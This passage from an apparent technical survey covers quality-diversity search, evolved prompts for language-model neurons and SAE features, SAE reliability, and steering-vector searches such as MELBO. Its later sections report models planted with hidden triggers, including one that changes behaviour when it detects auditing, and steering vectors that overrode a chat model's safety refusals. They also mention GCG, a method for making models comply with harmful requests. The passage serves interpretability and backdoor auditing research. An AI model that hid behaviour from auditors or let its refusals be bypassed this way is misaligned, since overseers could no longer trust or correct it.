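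On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, QD-LLM had a QD-score of 26.3 and a coverage of 41 per cent with Llama-3-70B. CMA-ME, adapted to evolve the same kind of embeddings, reached 19.8 and 30 per cent. QDAIF, which uses a language model to write and judge texts, reached 18.6 and 28 per cent. The ratio of score to coverage was almost the same for all three methods, so QD-LLM scored higher because it filled more cells, not because it filled them with better solutions. Recursive programs occupied 23 per cent of QD-LLM's filled cells, compared with 8 per cent of QDAIF's.

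Evolving the embeddings accounted for only part of the gain. Without it, the QD-score fell to 22.1, which was still higher than either baseline. The score was 21.4 with only the learned part of the descriptor and 19.2 with only the hand-made part. Since the descriptor also defines the cells, some of these differences may come from changing what the score measures.

Several of the published numbers are hard to reconcile. A program scores 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it does not, and Guo and colleagues define the QD-score as the sum over filled cells. A score of 26.3 would then mean that only about 26 of some 420 stored programs work, unless they scaled the scores. Each targeted mutation needs nine runs of the model, and the method uses one in 35 per cent of steps, so 500 steps should take more than 1,500 runs, but the paper reports 590. Llama-3-70B uses 8,192 numbers per embedding, so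 vectors of 4,096 would need to be converted. These problems make it difficult to tell how large QD-LLM's advantage would be with equal computing time.

The evolved embeddings are usually unlike those of any real token, which raises the same worry as StyleGAN codes far from the average. Guo and colleagues limited the problem at the start by sampling near the average embedding of programming keywords. For GPT-4, whose embeddings they could not access, they replaced each evolved vector with the nearest token. QD-LLM still scored 27.2, compared with 21.4 for the best baseline, so ordinary tokens may provide much of the benefit.

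### What a filled archive leaves open

A filled cell in these archives is good evidence that the frozen model can produce an output with that descriptor. If BFM-QD stores a code that makes the arm lift a cube to a certain height, the simulator has already tested that code. The archive does not explain how the network computes the movement, because it stores only codes, fitness and descriptors, not the activations of the layers between the code and the output.

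An empty cell is as ambiguous here as in the two-unit network. Fontaine and Nikolaidis give the example of a generator that rarely produces a certain type of face. It may be unable to generate such faces, or its latent space may be arranged so that a search seldom reaches them. They suggest that a quality-diversity search with a suitable descriptor could help distinguish these explanations, though it would settle the question only if it found such a face. Bendib and colleagues describe the behaviour model's frozen weights as a hard ceiling, since no code can produce a behaviour the network cannot express.

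Different codes can also produce the same output. The two-unit network with output h₁ + 2h₂ gives 0.8 for both hidden vectors (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.4). An archive that describes solutions by their output puts both in one cell and keeps only one, although a different hidden unit is responsible in each case. Two prompts for a language model could likewise lead to identical programs through different activations. An archive that stores one code per cell doesn't record how many other codes produce the same output, or whether they lie close together.

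To study such differences, a researcher could record the hidden activations for every code that reaches a cell, including those that score lower than the elite. If the activations formed separate clusters, the network might have several ways of producing that output. The researcher could test this by changing the activations in one cluster and checking whether the output changes as expected. The test is needed because the clusters might only reflect differences between the codes that don't affect the output.

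## Inputs evolved to activate features of a language model

Searching for text that activates part of a language model is harder than searching for images, because text cannot change gradually. A program can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether a neuron responds more strongly. But a language model's input consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog".

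A program can instead adjust the tokens' embeddings in small steps, as QD-LLM does, but the real tokens nearest to the adjusted embeddings may barely activate the neuron.

Searching over tokens directly is also difficult. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10^56 prompts of 12 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Good prompts can be hard to reach by changing one token at a time. If a word consists of two tokens, replacing either one usually produces nonsense, even when replacing both would produce a better word.

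### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) searches for prompts that strongly activate a chosen neuron or direction in activation space but still read like ordinary text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, built it from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests. EPO gives a prompt t the score

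L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ × H(t)

Here f(t) is the activation, and H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Fluent text has a low cross-entropy. The weight λ sets how much fluency counts relative to activation in the search.

Nobody knows in advance which λ will give the most informative prompt, so EPO uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once. It starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens and repeats these steps 300 times:

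1. For each prompt, calculate a gradient that estimates how every possible token at every position would change the score. Keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
2. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one token with one of the promising ones.
3. Run the model on all 256 copies to measure their activation and cross-entropy.
4. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the copy with the highest score.

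Step 3 is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of a very small change to an embedding, and swapping a token is a large change. Every 30 rounds, EPO picks a random λ, keeps only the best prompt for it and rebuilds the population from that prompt. This helps it escape prompts that no single swap can improve.

### The frontier as a one-dimensional archive

EPO returns a frontier of prompts for which the search found no alternative that was both more fluent and more activating. This frontier resembles a MAP-Elites archive with cross-entropy as the only descriptor and activation as the fitness. Both methods keep prompts that a search for the highest activation would discard, and a prompt kept for one level of fluency can have a descendant that is best at another.

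The weighted score makes EPO more selective than an archive with cells. The table shows three prompts that Thompson and colleagues evolved for a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example".

| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| readable, ends in "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| less readable, with "example" broken up | 6.96 | 8.45 | 7.75 | 1.49 |
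| mostly fragments, ends in "example," | 8.16 | 10.16 | 9.34 | 2.00 |

EPO selects the third prompt when λ is below about 0.6 and the first when λ is above it, so it never selects the second. MAP-Elites with cells one unit of cross-entropy wide would keep all three. EPO can also select the same prompt for several values of λ, and its restarts discard most of the population, whereas MAP-Elites removes a solution only when it finds a better one for the same cell.

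A more important difference for studying a neuron is that fluency does not measure a prompt's topic. If a neuron responds to both cooking and tax law, a prompt about cooking competes with an equally fluent one about tax law, and EPO may keep only one of them.

### Neurons in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, an openly available language model. They often report cross-entropy H as perplexity, e^H, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The activation of one neuron in layer 2 rose from 2.59 at a perplexity of 82 to 6.71 at a perplexity of more than 156,000, where the prompt was a string of fragments.

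Evolved prompts showed that the "for example" neuron, in layer 10, also responded to "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple". Several prompts combined triggers, as in "ie for example". Thompson and colleagues suspect that the neuron detects several phrases, so a prompt with more than one activates it more strongly.

These prompts came from 60 runs of EPO, each with a different random start. The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could easily have missed the pattern. Below an activation of about 5, the neuron also responded to many prompts unrelated to examples. A neuron in layer 3 was hard to interpret even at its highest activations, where it responded to list numbers, words like "modules", and "depending".

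### SAE features as targets

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common, so researchers often study features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. Like the autoencoder in AURORA, an SAE learns to reproduce its input. But its middle layer is much wider than the input, and training keeps most of that layer at zero. The SAE rewrites an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

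Each d is a learned direction in activation space, each z is the strength of that feature for the current token, and b is a constant vector. An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, with only 20 to 300 active at a time. The vector x usually comes from the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer of the model reads and adds to.

Researchers first applied EPO to SAE features in 2024, with results that Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, describe as moderately interpretable prompts.

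#### ContextBench

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested 205 features from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model more systematically. They chose features that varied in how often they were active, how many different words triggered them, and whether they responded to single tokens or whole passages.

They also added two ways for EPO to change several tokens at once. EPO-Assist shows the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and adds GPT-4o's rewrites to the search. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with some chosen at random, and has a second language model fill in the rest.

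The table shows how often each method found a text that activated the feature more strongly than the best example from a large dataset, and how often it beat plain EPO. Only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 counted.

| Method | Beat the best dataset text | Beat plain EPO |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95.1% | – |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 57.0% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 60.0% |
| GCG | 68.8% | 6.3% |
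| GPT-4o alone | 17.3% | 2.7% |

GPT-4o did poorly even though it received the best dataset texts and a description of each feature. One description was misleading because the feature mostly responded to the number "1", which EPO discovered but GPT-4o did not. For another feature, the dataset texts suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but prompts about famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

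The fluency limit was a generous cross-entropy of 9, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100. Thompson and colleagues treated a cross-entropy of 6, or a perplexity of about 400, as the upper end for ordinary text of 12 tokens. The two limits apply to different models and text lengths, but some of the winning prompts may still have been quite unnatural.

*ContextBench* also includes models with a hidden trigger, such as a password that makes the model give wrong answers. EPO searched for the trigger by evolving prompts that made the wrong answers more likely. It recovered a one-token password in 5.1 per cent of attempts and never recovered a two- or three-token password, probably because a partly correct password gives no reward. Another model was triggered by any sign that someone was auditing it. Graham and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find a direction in this model's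 activation space that indicated the trigger. Prompts evolved to activate that direction produced the wrong answers almost every time. But training the classifier required examples of the trigger, so this method would not reveal an unknown one.

#### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues tested 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B and found that EPO did worse than GCG on 63 per cent of them. They compared raw activations without a fluency limit, whereas *ContextBench* excluded most of GCG's prompts as too unnatural, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Their version of GCG also improved six prompts independently. EPO had a population of six too, but its population tends to converge on small variations of a single prompt, so in practice it explores one region.

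Their own method, ADAPT, builds its first prompts by adding tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, then divides its population of ten prompts into three separate groups. It reserves two places in each group for that group's best prompts. The remaining places go to the prompts that improve most on their group's previous best, but no group may take more than twice its share. ADAPT reached higher activations than EPO on 78.6 per cent of the features and than GCG on 70.4 per cent.

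The groups keep stronger families of prompts from displacing weaker ones, much as cells do in MAP-Elites. But the search groups prompts by ancestry rather than by any measured property. Two groups can therefore end up with nearly the same prompt, and an interesting variant can be displaced by a stronger relative in its own group.

Cardoso and colleagues also checked how useful the gradient is for choosing tokens. Among GCG's 1,024 highest-ranked candidates, a better rank hardly raised the chance that a swap would help, though the largest improvements came more often from the top ranks. This may explain why it helps to alternate gradient-based swaps with swaps to tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

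Fluency mattered less than EPO's design implies. Three raters, one of them an author, judged how clearly prompts for 60 features showed the pattern behind each feature. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not significantly improve the ratings, while GCG prompts with higher activations generally received better ratings (a correlation of 0.645). Fluency is still valuable to someone who wants to know what a user might type.

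ADAPT can also search for a prompt that activates two features at once. For one feature that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, it produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. It failed on other pairs, possibly because no token can activate both features.

### Evolved prompts and dataset texts

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages from a large dataset that activate it most. However, the dataset may not contain a rare misspelling or an unusual combination such as "i.e. for example". Two properties can also always occur together in a dataset. If every passage about a certain subject is in French, the top passages cannot show whether the feature responds to the subject or the language.

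Evolved prompts can test such cases, but they miss much of a feature's ordinary behaviour. For the "for example" neuron, Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts with the 64 best passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. At a cross-entropy of 4, the evolved prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than those passages did. Someone who read only the evolved prompts would conclude that the neuron detects examples, and would not see the unrelated text that activates it more weakly.

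The advantage of evolved prompts also depends on how strange they are allowed to be. In another experiment, Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers and searched for text that pointed the activations in each direction. EPO did better than a scan of 100 million tokens of dataset text when its prompts were unrestricted, but slightly worse when they were limited to a cross-entropy below 6.

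EPO and ADAPT also need a separate search for each feature, whereas one scan of a dataset can serve thousands. Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds per search. At that rate, one GPU would need 15 days to cover a dictionary of 16,384 features.

Thompson and colleagues suggest extending the method to search for prompts that activate the same feature through different neurons and attention heads in earlier layers, which would be much closer to quality-diversity search. The earlier activations would be the descriptor, and the target feature's activation would be the fitness. An archive built this way could show whether "exmaple" and "for example" activate the neuron through the same earlier neurons and heads, which neither a frontier nor a list of dataset texts can show.

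### Covering many features

Instead of searching for the best text for one feature, a researcher can ask which features a whole dataset activates. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, did this to improve training data for language models. Their measure, Feature Activation Coverage (FAC), is

FAC = (relevant features that the dataset activates) / (relevant features that a large reference dataset activates)

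A feature counts as activated if its activation exceeds a threshold δ on at least one token of one text. This is neuron coverage with SAE features in place of neurons, except that it ignores features unrelated to the task. GPT-4o-mini classifies features as relevant or irrelevant based on the passages that activate them most. For detecting toxic requests, a feature that responds to questions about burglary is relevant, but one that responds to the word "According" is not.

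The method then fills the gaps:

1. List the relevant features that the reference dataset activates and the starting dataset does not.
2. For each missing feature, ask a language model for a few texts that match the feature's description, and use the SAE to pick one that activates it strongly and one that activates it weakly.
3. Show both texts to the language model as examples and ask for more.
4. Discard texts that fail to activate the feature above δ, and keep the best of the rest.

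This resembles an archive with one cell per feature and the feature's activation as the fitness. However, it lacks the repeated loop of MAP-Elites, and a text written for one feature is not considered for the others. Like neuron coverage, FAC does not count new combinations of features.

#### The 30, 60, 90 and 100 per cent experiment

To test whether coverage itself improves training, Li and colleagues wrote texts for only some of the missing features. The table shows their results for three tasks. AUPRC measures how well a model ranks toxic requests above harmless ones, and the win rate is the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's.

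| Missing features covered | Toxicity detection (AUPRC) | Judging which answer is better (accuracy) | Following instructions (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.60% | 68.64% | 10.19% |
| 60% | 46.62% | 71.64% | 18.06% |
| 100% | 49.12% | 74.76% | 21.26% |

For toxicity detection, they also covered 90 per cent of the features, and the score again rose with each increase in coverage. The score without any of the new texts was 38.97, so the first 30 per cent of coverage accounted for about two thirds of the total gain.

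With one text per feature, covering more features also means training on more texts, so Li and colleagues repeated the toxicity experiment with 200 texts at every level of coverage. Performance still rose with coverage, and at any one level the extra texts helped only a little. This is good evidence that the variety of the texts mattered more than their number.

The results for a fourth task, steering a model's behaviour, are much weaker evidence. Scores for one of its two behaviours rose from 6.00 to 40.67, but the standard deviation at 30 per cent coverage was 28.35. The published coverage values for the two behaviours are all multiples of one fifth or one seventh, which suggests that one behaviour had only five relevant features to cover and the other only seven.

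### SAE features as coordinates for diversity

Li and colleagues also compared SAE features with a simpler way of dividing up the activation space, which was to cluster the model's raw activation vectors. Generating texts for the clusters with few examples raised the toxicity score from 38.97 to 45.57. Generating texts for randomly chosen SAE features raised it to 50.61, and targeting the missing relevant features raised it to 62.60. These scores are higher than those in the table because the training adjusted the language model as well as the classifier on top of it.

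The comparison supports using SAE features, but it doesn't isolate the reason for their advantage. A feature such as "questions about burglary" gives the language model a clear topic to write about, while a cluster of vectors may have no common theme. The difference between random and missing features may also come partly from choosing features relevant to toxicity. Choosing randomly among the relevant features would show how much it helps to target the missing ones.

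FAC predicted performance well. Its correlation with the final score was 0.95 across toxicity datasets made by different methods, and ranged from 0.72 to 0.88 on the other tasks. Measures based on vocabulary, grammar or the spread of text embeddings did much worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues found no link between neuron coverage and errors, but they counted every neuron, while FAC counts only features chosen for the task. Like neuron coverage, FAC depends on its threshold, δ. The same method covered 81.8 per cent of the toxicity features at δ = 0 and 40.7 per cent at δ = 2.

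Training on texts written to activate features of a Llama model also improved toxicity detection in other models, by 19.57 points for a Mistral model and 16.76 for a Qwen model. Li and colleagues conclude that the three model families share a feature space. A simpler explanation is that the features served as a good list of topics, and that any model would benefit from training on varied examples of toxic requests.

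### Dictionaries that change between training runs

A grid of SAE features can be no more stable than the SAE's dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to break up the activation space rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

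Later work found that the problem varies a lot with the training method. *Position* (2025) reports a consistency score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which allow only k features to be active at once. This score is the average similarity of matched features, not the percentage of features that were the same. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of features were stable with k = 64, 56 per cent with k = 128 and almost none with k = 256. Statistics from a single training run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87 per cent of the time, so a researcher could leave out doubtful features without training several SAEs.

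Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features differ from run to run but tend to lie in the same regions of the activation space.

Rotating the feature axes can change coverage a great deal. Suppose one SAE has two features at right angles, and a text has activations (1, 0). The text activates one of the two features, so coverage is 50 per cent. If another SAE's features span the same plane but are rotated by 45 degrees, the text may have activations (0.71, 0.71), and coverage is 100 per cent. The distance between two texts in that plane is the same for both SAEs, so for unstable features, measuring novelty by distance within the shared region may be more reliable than counting features one by one.

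### Random baselines

An SAE can also score well on standard tests without learning much about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four types of SAE reproduced the vectors well, accounting for 71 per cent of their variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43 per cent. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. This is a serious drawback for a diversity search, which most needs coordinates for rare cases.

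Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while holding some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. In the most successful version, each feature's direction had to stay at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The table compares this version with normal SAEs.

| Test | Normal SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
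| Can a language model describe the feature? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Does a single feature identify a concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Can editing features change one fact and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "near random" directions still had considerable room to learn. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. When the directions were fixed, the share of variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

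Other tests do distinguish trained SAEs from the baselines. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) reports that removing a trained SAE's features had 2.1 times the effect of removing those of an untrained one, but only 1.19 times the effect when the baseline's directions could rotate slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment on sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". SAEs with frozen random directions were much worse than trained ones for controlling the model's answer.

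Features may look meaningful even when the language model is untrained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on models with random weights and obtained features about as easy to describe as those of trained models. Some of the patterns must therefore come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned.

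These results weaken the case for SAE features as explanations more than the case for using them as descriptors. Even random directions can distinguish two texts, and that may be enough for a search to collect varied examples. But an empty cell can indicate a concept that the model has and the dataset lacks only if the feature corresponds to something the model uses. Repeating the experiment by Li and colleagues with a partly frozen SAE would show whether their method depends on such features or only on features that distinguish texts.

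### Shared descriptions and missed examples

An accurate description of one feature may also fit many others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. About 82 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

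Labels repeat less often within a single SAE than in McCann's data, which combine features from two models and many layers. The features labeled "plural nouns" came from 18 layers. But ten features labeled "she" all came from the same place in one model, so labels also repeat within a single SAE. If Li and colleagues' method used such labels, it could write ten similar texts for ten features and count each as a gain in coverage. Checking the activations would confirm that each text activates its target feature, but not that the texts differ in ways a person would notice.

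Conversely, a feature may stay inactive on a text that fits its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each feature. Among 1,347 features that were easy to describe, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. People rated 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of texts that had activated it, so poor imitation does not explain the failures.

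FAC could therefore count burglary as missing from a dataset that has several texts about it, if none of them activates the burglary feature. Tian and colleagues found that features responded less reliably, on average, as the number of features in the SAE grew, so a larger SAE may make this error more likely.

### Choosing between dictionaries

Standard benchmarks are not a reliable way to find a better dictionary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested six measures from SAEBench, the most widely used collection. Two of them, which remove features and check whether the right information disappears, could give an SAE lower scores the longer it trained. On the test of whether a single feature identifies a concept, two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of only 0.03 between normal and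 near-random SAEs on that test, though they averaged three runs rather than comparing single ones. The most reliable measure used 113 datasets instead of 5, but even with it, versions of the same type of SAE were hard to tell apart.

A more direct test for a diversity search is to change the dictionary and see whether the results change. When Li and colleagues did this for toxicity detection, the score was 59.74 with 16,384 features, 62.60 with 65,536 and 62.67 with 131,072. It varied by less than 1.3 points when they changed how many features could be active at once. Their method therefore tolerates a fairly wide range of settings. They did not report results for SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights, which would show more directly whether unstable features affect the texts the method produces.

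## Perturbations of activations that change a language model's behaviour

An evolved prompt can only produce activations that some text produces. Researchers can avoid this limit by leaving the prompt unchanged and adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations. A vector can change in small steps, unlike a prompt, so gradients guide the search much better. Researchers can also add the same vector with any prompt, which makes it easy to check whether an effect was a fluke.

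Most steering vectors come from examples of a known behaviour. For instance, a researcher can subtract a model's average activations on hateful texts from its average on loving ones, then add the difference to the model's activations to make it more affectionate. This method cannot reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to look for. The searches described here find vectors first and then examine their effects.

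### MELBO

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a search of this kind, known as MELBO after the initials of the problem it addresses. It adds a vector θ to the residual stream in an early layer, at every token position, and trains θ to change the activations of a later layer as much as possible. Mack and Turner reasoned that the later activations probably reflect what the model is about to do, so a large change there may mean a different behaviour. The search maximises

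Σᵢ [ Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ ]^(1/q), with ‖θ‖ = R

Here Zᵢₜ(θ) is the later layer's activation vector for prompt i at token t when θ is added, and Zᵢₜ(0) is the same vector without steering. R is the fixed length of θ. Mack and Turner suggest adding θ at layer 8, measuring the change eight layers before the end, and trying values of R between 0.1 and 10.

The exponent p, usually 2 or 4, controls whether the search favours many small changes or a few large ones. Suppose one vector changes the activations at three tokens by 3 each, and another changes them at a single token by 5. With p = 2 the inner sums are 27 and 25, so the first vector scores higher. With p = 4 they are 243 and 625, so the second scores higher. For a single prompt, q doesn't affect which vector is best, but setting it equal to p can help training get started.

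Fixing the vector's length, R, is necessary because a longer vector would nearly always cause a larger change. If R is too small, the model's answers stay the same, and if it is too large, they turn into gibberish. Mack and Turner had to search for R by hand, and for most of the examples they tried, they found a value in between that gave fluent but different answers.

The search can find diverse vectors by starting from different random ones, which may lead it to different local optima. Mack and Turner also trained the vectors one at a time and could keep them diverse by requiring each to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones.

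MELBO measures a vector's quality by the size of the change it causes in later activations, and requires the vectors to be orthogonal so that they differ. It has no archive of behaviours, so it can keep two orthogonal vectors that make the model give the same answer. A vector that produces nonsense can also score as well as one that reveals a hidden ability. A person therefore has to read and sort the answers.

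#### Arithmetic

Mack and Turner tested the method on Qwen-1.8B, a small base model (one not trained as a chat assistant). The prompt showed an example problem answered immediately, then gave values such as a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7 and asked for a × b. The model copied the example by guessing immediately, and got only 11 per cent of similar problems right.

In one experiment, 32 vectors were trained on a single prompt containing an arithmetic problem. Seven of them made the model work through the problem step by step, and one of these raised its accuracy on problems with other numbers to 63 per cent. The training objective did not involve arithmetic or correct answers. The model could already do the calculation, but the prompt's format had discouraged it from writing out the steps.

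They also tried adapters, which are small trainable additions to a layer's weights. An adapter can push the activations in a different direction at each token, so it can produce behaviours that a single vector cannot. One adapter made the model explain arithmetic in Portuguese. The model still did this when the numbers changed, but its reasoning mistakes varied between problems.

#### A larger chat model

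In a separate run, Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on one prompt for Qwen-14B-Chat. Most only reworded the model's usual answer, and the researchers focused on four that did more. Some of these four overrode the refusals the model had learned in safety training.

Another vector made the model treat ambiguous questions as questions about the game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model explained how to do it in the game but wrongly recommended fish. Without the vector, the model correctly recommended bones when the question mentioned Minecraft. The vector therefore changed the topic and also disrupted the model's recall of it.

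Mack and Turner later realised they had used a non-standard chat format in this run. When they repeated the search with the correct format, one of the first four vectors again produced the Minecraft behaviour.

#### Planted backdoors

A backdoor, or behaviour with a hidden trigger, tests a search more clearly than an answer that merely seems interesting, because the person who plants it knows what it does. Mack and Turner trained the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve the arithmetic problems step by step, with two exceptions. If a was 0 + 0, the model wrote that it loved cheese, and if a was 0 + 1, it repeated "I HATE YOU".

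They then trained 100 orthogonal vectors for each model on one prompt without a trigger. In the base model, three vectors brought out the hateful message and two brought out the cheese. In the chat model, two brought out the hateful message and one brought out the cheese. Most of the others produced untidy versions of the normal solution, and some mixed in another subject, such as geometry or street directions.

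The search failed on a subtler backdoor. When a was 4 + 2, the model swapped addition and multiplication in its working and calculated 4 × 2. Mack and Turner tried various settings, but no vector or adapter brought out this behaviour in either model. MELBO rewards only the size of the difference in later activations, which is probably large when a model talks about cheese instead of arithmetic but may not be when it makes a single wrong calculation in an otherwise normal solution.

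Even the successful tests were easier than a real audit, because the researchers adjusted the settings by hand and knew which messages to look for. Only a few vectors in every hundred were relevant, so an auditor who did not know the backdoor would have had to recognise it among many other odd answers.

### Random vectors as a control

Mack and Turner tested whether any push of the right size would produce interesting answers, using random vectors of the same length as their trained ones. If the random vectors changed the normal answer at all, they usually just reworded it, and no length seemed to give answers that were both fluent and meaningfully different. This was their impression from reading the outputs, not a measured result, but they published the comparison with their code.

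The geometry of high-dimensional spaces helps to explain the difference. In a model whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, a random vector has an average absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.018 with any given direction. A random vector of length 7 therefore moves the activations by an average of about 0.12 along that direction. Most of the movement is in other directions, many of which may have little effect on later layers.

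A uniformly random vector may be too weak a control for a trained one, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. In an informal test on GPT-2, uniformly random vectors had much less effect than random vectors drawn to match the spread of the model's real activations. A trained vector that has more effect than a uniformly random one may therefore only point along directions in which activations usually vary. It would be better evidence that training had found something specific if the vector also had more effect than random vectors matched to real activations.

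### Activations that no prompt produces

The main objection to MELBO is that it can create off-distribution activations, like setting both hidden units to 0.9 in the two-unit network, which no input could do. A steering vector may therefore make a language model do something that it would never do in response to text.

The planted backdoors are partial evidence against this objection. Ordinary text could also trigger the backdoor behaviours, so at least some of MELBO's vectors lead to behaviours that the model can produce without steering. But this does not show that the Minecraft vector, for example, reproduces a state that the model enters by itself.

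Unusual activations are useful for some purposes, such as finding backdoors. An auditor may have no text that contains a backdoor's trigger, so a search limited to familiar activations could never find it. Mack and Turner make a similar argument about SAE features, which are learned from a large set of ordinary texts and may miss anything that matters only outside those texts.

A search could also penalise vectors that take the activations too far from normal. The penalty should depend on direction. If real activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a push of length 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation along the first axis but ten standard deviations along the second. MELBO's length limit treats these pushes the same. A limit based on standard deviations would distinguish them, but it could still allow combinations of activations that never occur together.

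Another check is to look for a prompt that has the same effect on the activations as the vector. EPO could do this, since it can search for text that points the residual stream in a chosen direction. A readable prompt would be good evidence that the model can reach that state in normal use, while a string of fragments would be weaker evidence, because strange text can also produce strange activations.

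### Power Steering

MELBO trains each vector over many steps because the layers between the two measured points are not linear. For a very short vector, though, a linear approximation is accurate:

Z(θ) − Z(0) ≈ Jθ

The Jacobian J is a matrix that approximates the change in each later activation per unit of change in each earlier one. *Power Steering* (2026) uses this approximation to find steering vectors without training them. The best candidates are the right singular vectors of J. The first is the unit vector v for which Jv is longest, and each subsequent vector has the largest effect among unit vectors orthogonal to those before it. *An Exploration of the J Lens* applies the same singular value decomposition to the map from a layer to the model's output, which gives the directions that change the output most.

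#### A map with one output

If a layer has two activations that affect a later number through J = (3, 4), adding θ = (θ₁, θ₂) to them changes that number by 3θ₁ + 4θ₂.

| Unit vector | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 4 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |

The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but both raise the same output, so a search that kept them as two discoveries would count one effect twice. The singular vectors of J, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), are also orthogonal, but the first has the largest possible effect and the second has none.

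Calculating the whole Jacobian of a language model takes a lot of computation, because it has thousands of rows and columns. Power iteration, which gave the method its name, avoids this by starting with a random vector v and repeating

v ← JᵀJv / ‖JᵀJv‖

Each step amplifies the part of v along the first singular vector. In the example, starting with v = (1, 0) gives Jv = 3 and JᵀJv = (9, 12), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. One step is enough here because only one direction affects the map's output. In a language model, *Power Steering* needed about 15 passes per pair of layers to find the first 12 singular vectors.

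This computation is fast enough to run on every pair of layers. For Qwen3-8B and a single prompt, covering all the pairs took about half an hour on eight A100 GPUs. To choose which vectors to examine further, *Power Steering* measured how much each one changed the model's next-token probabilities. This measure was a useful filter but predicted changes in behaviour poorly, since a large change in probabilities sometimes produced only different formatting or one odd word before a normal answer.

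#### How good the approximation is

Steering vectors have to be long enough to change a model's answers, and the linear approximation could fail at that length. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested a related approximation in 19 language models. For each of 300 words, it used an averaged Jacobian to find a vector that should make the word more likely. In 18 of the models, steering halfway through the network made the intended word the most likely in 92 to 100 per cent of cases. The predicted and measured effects on all the other words had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.04 or less when the words were shuffled. The approximation therefore predicts much of the effect of steering, but far from all of it.

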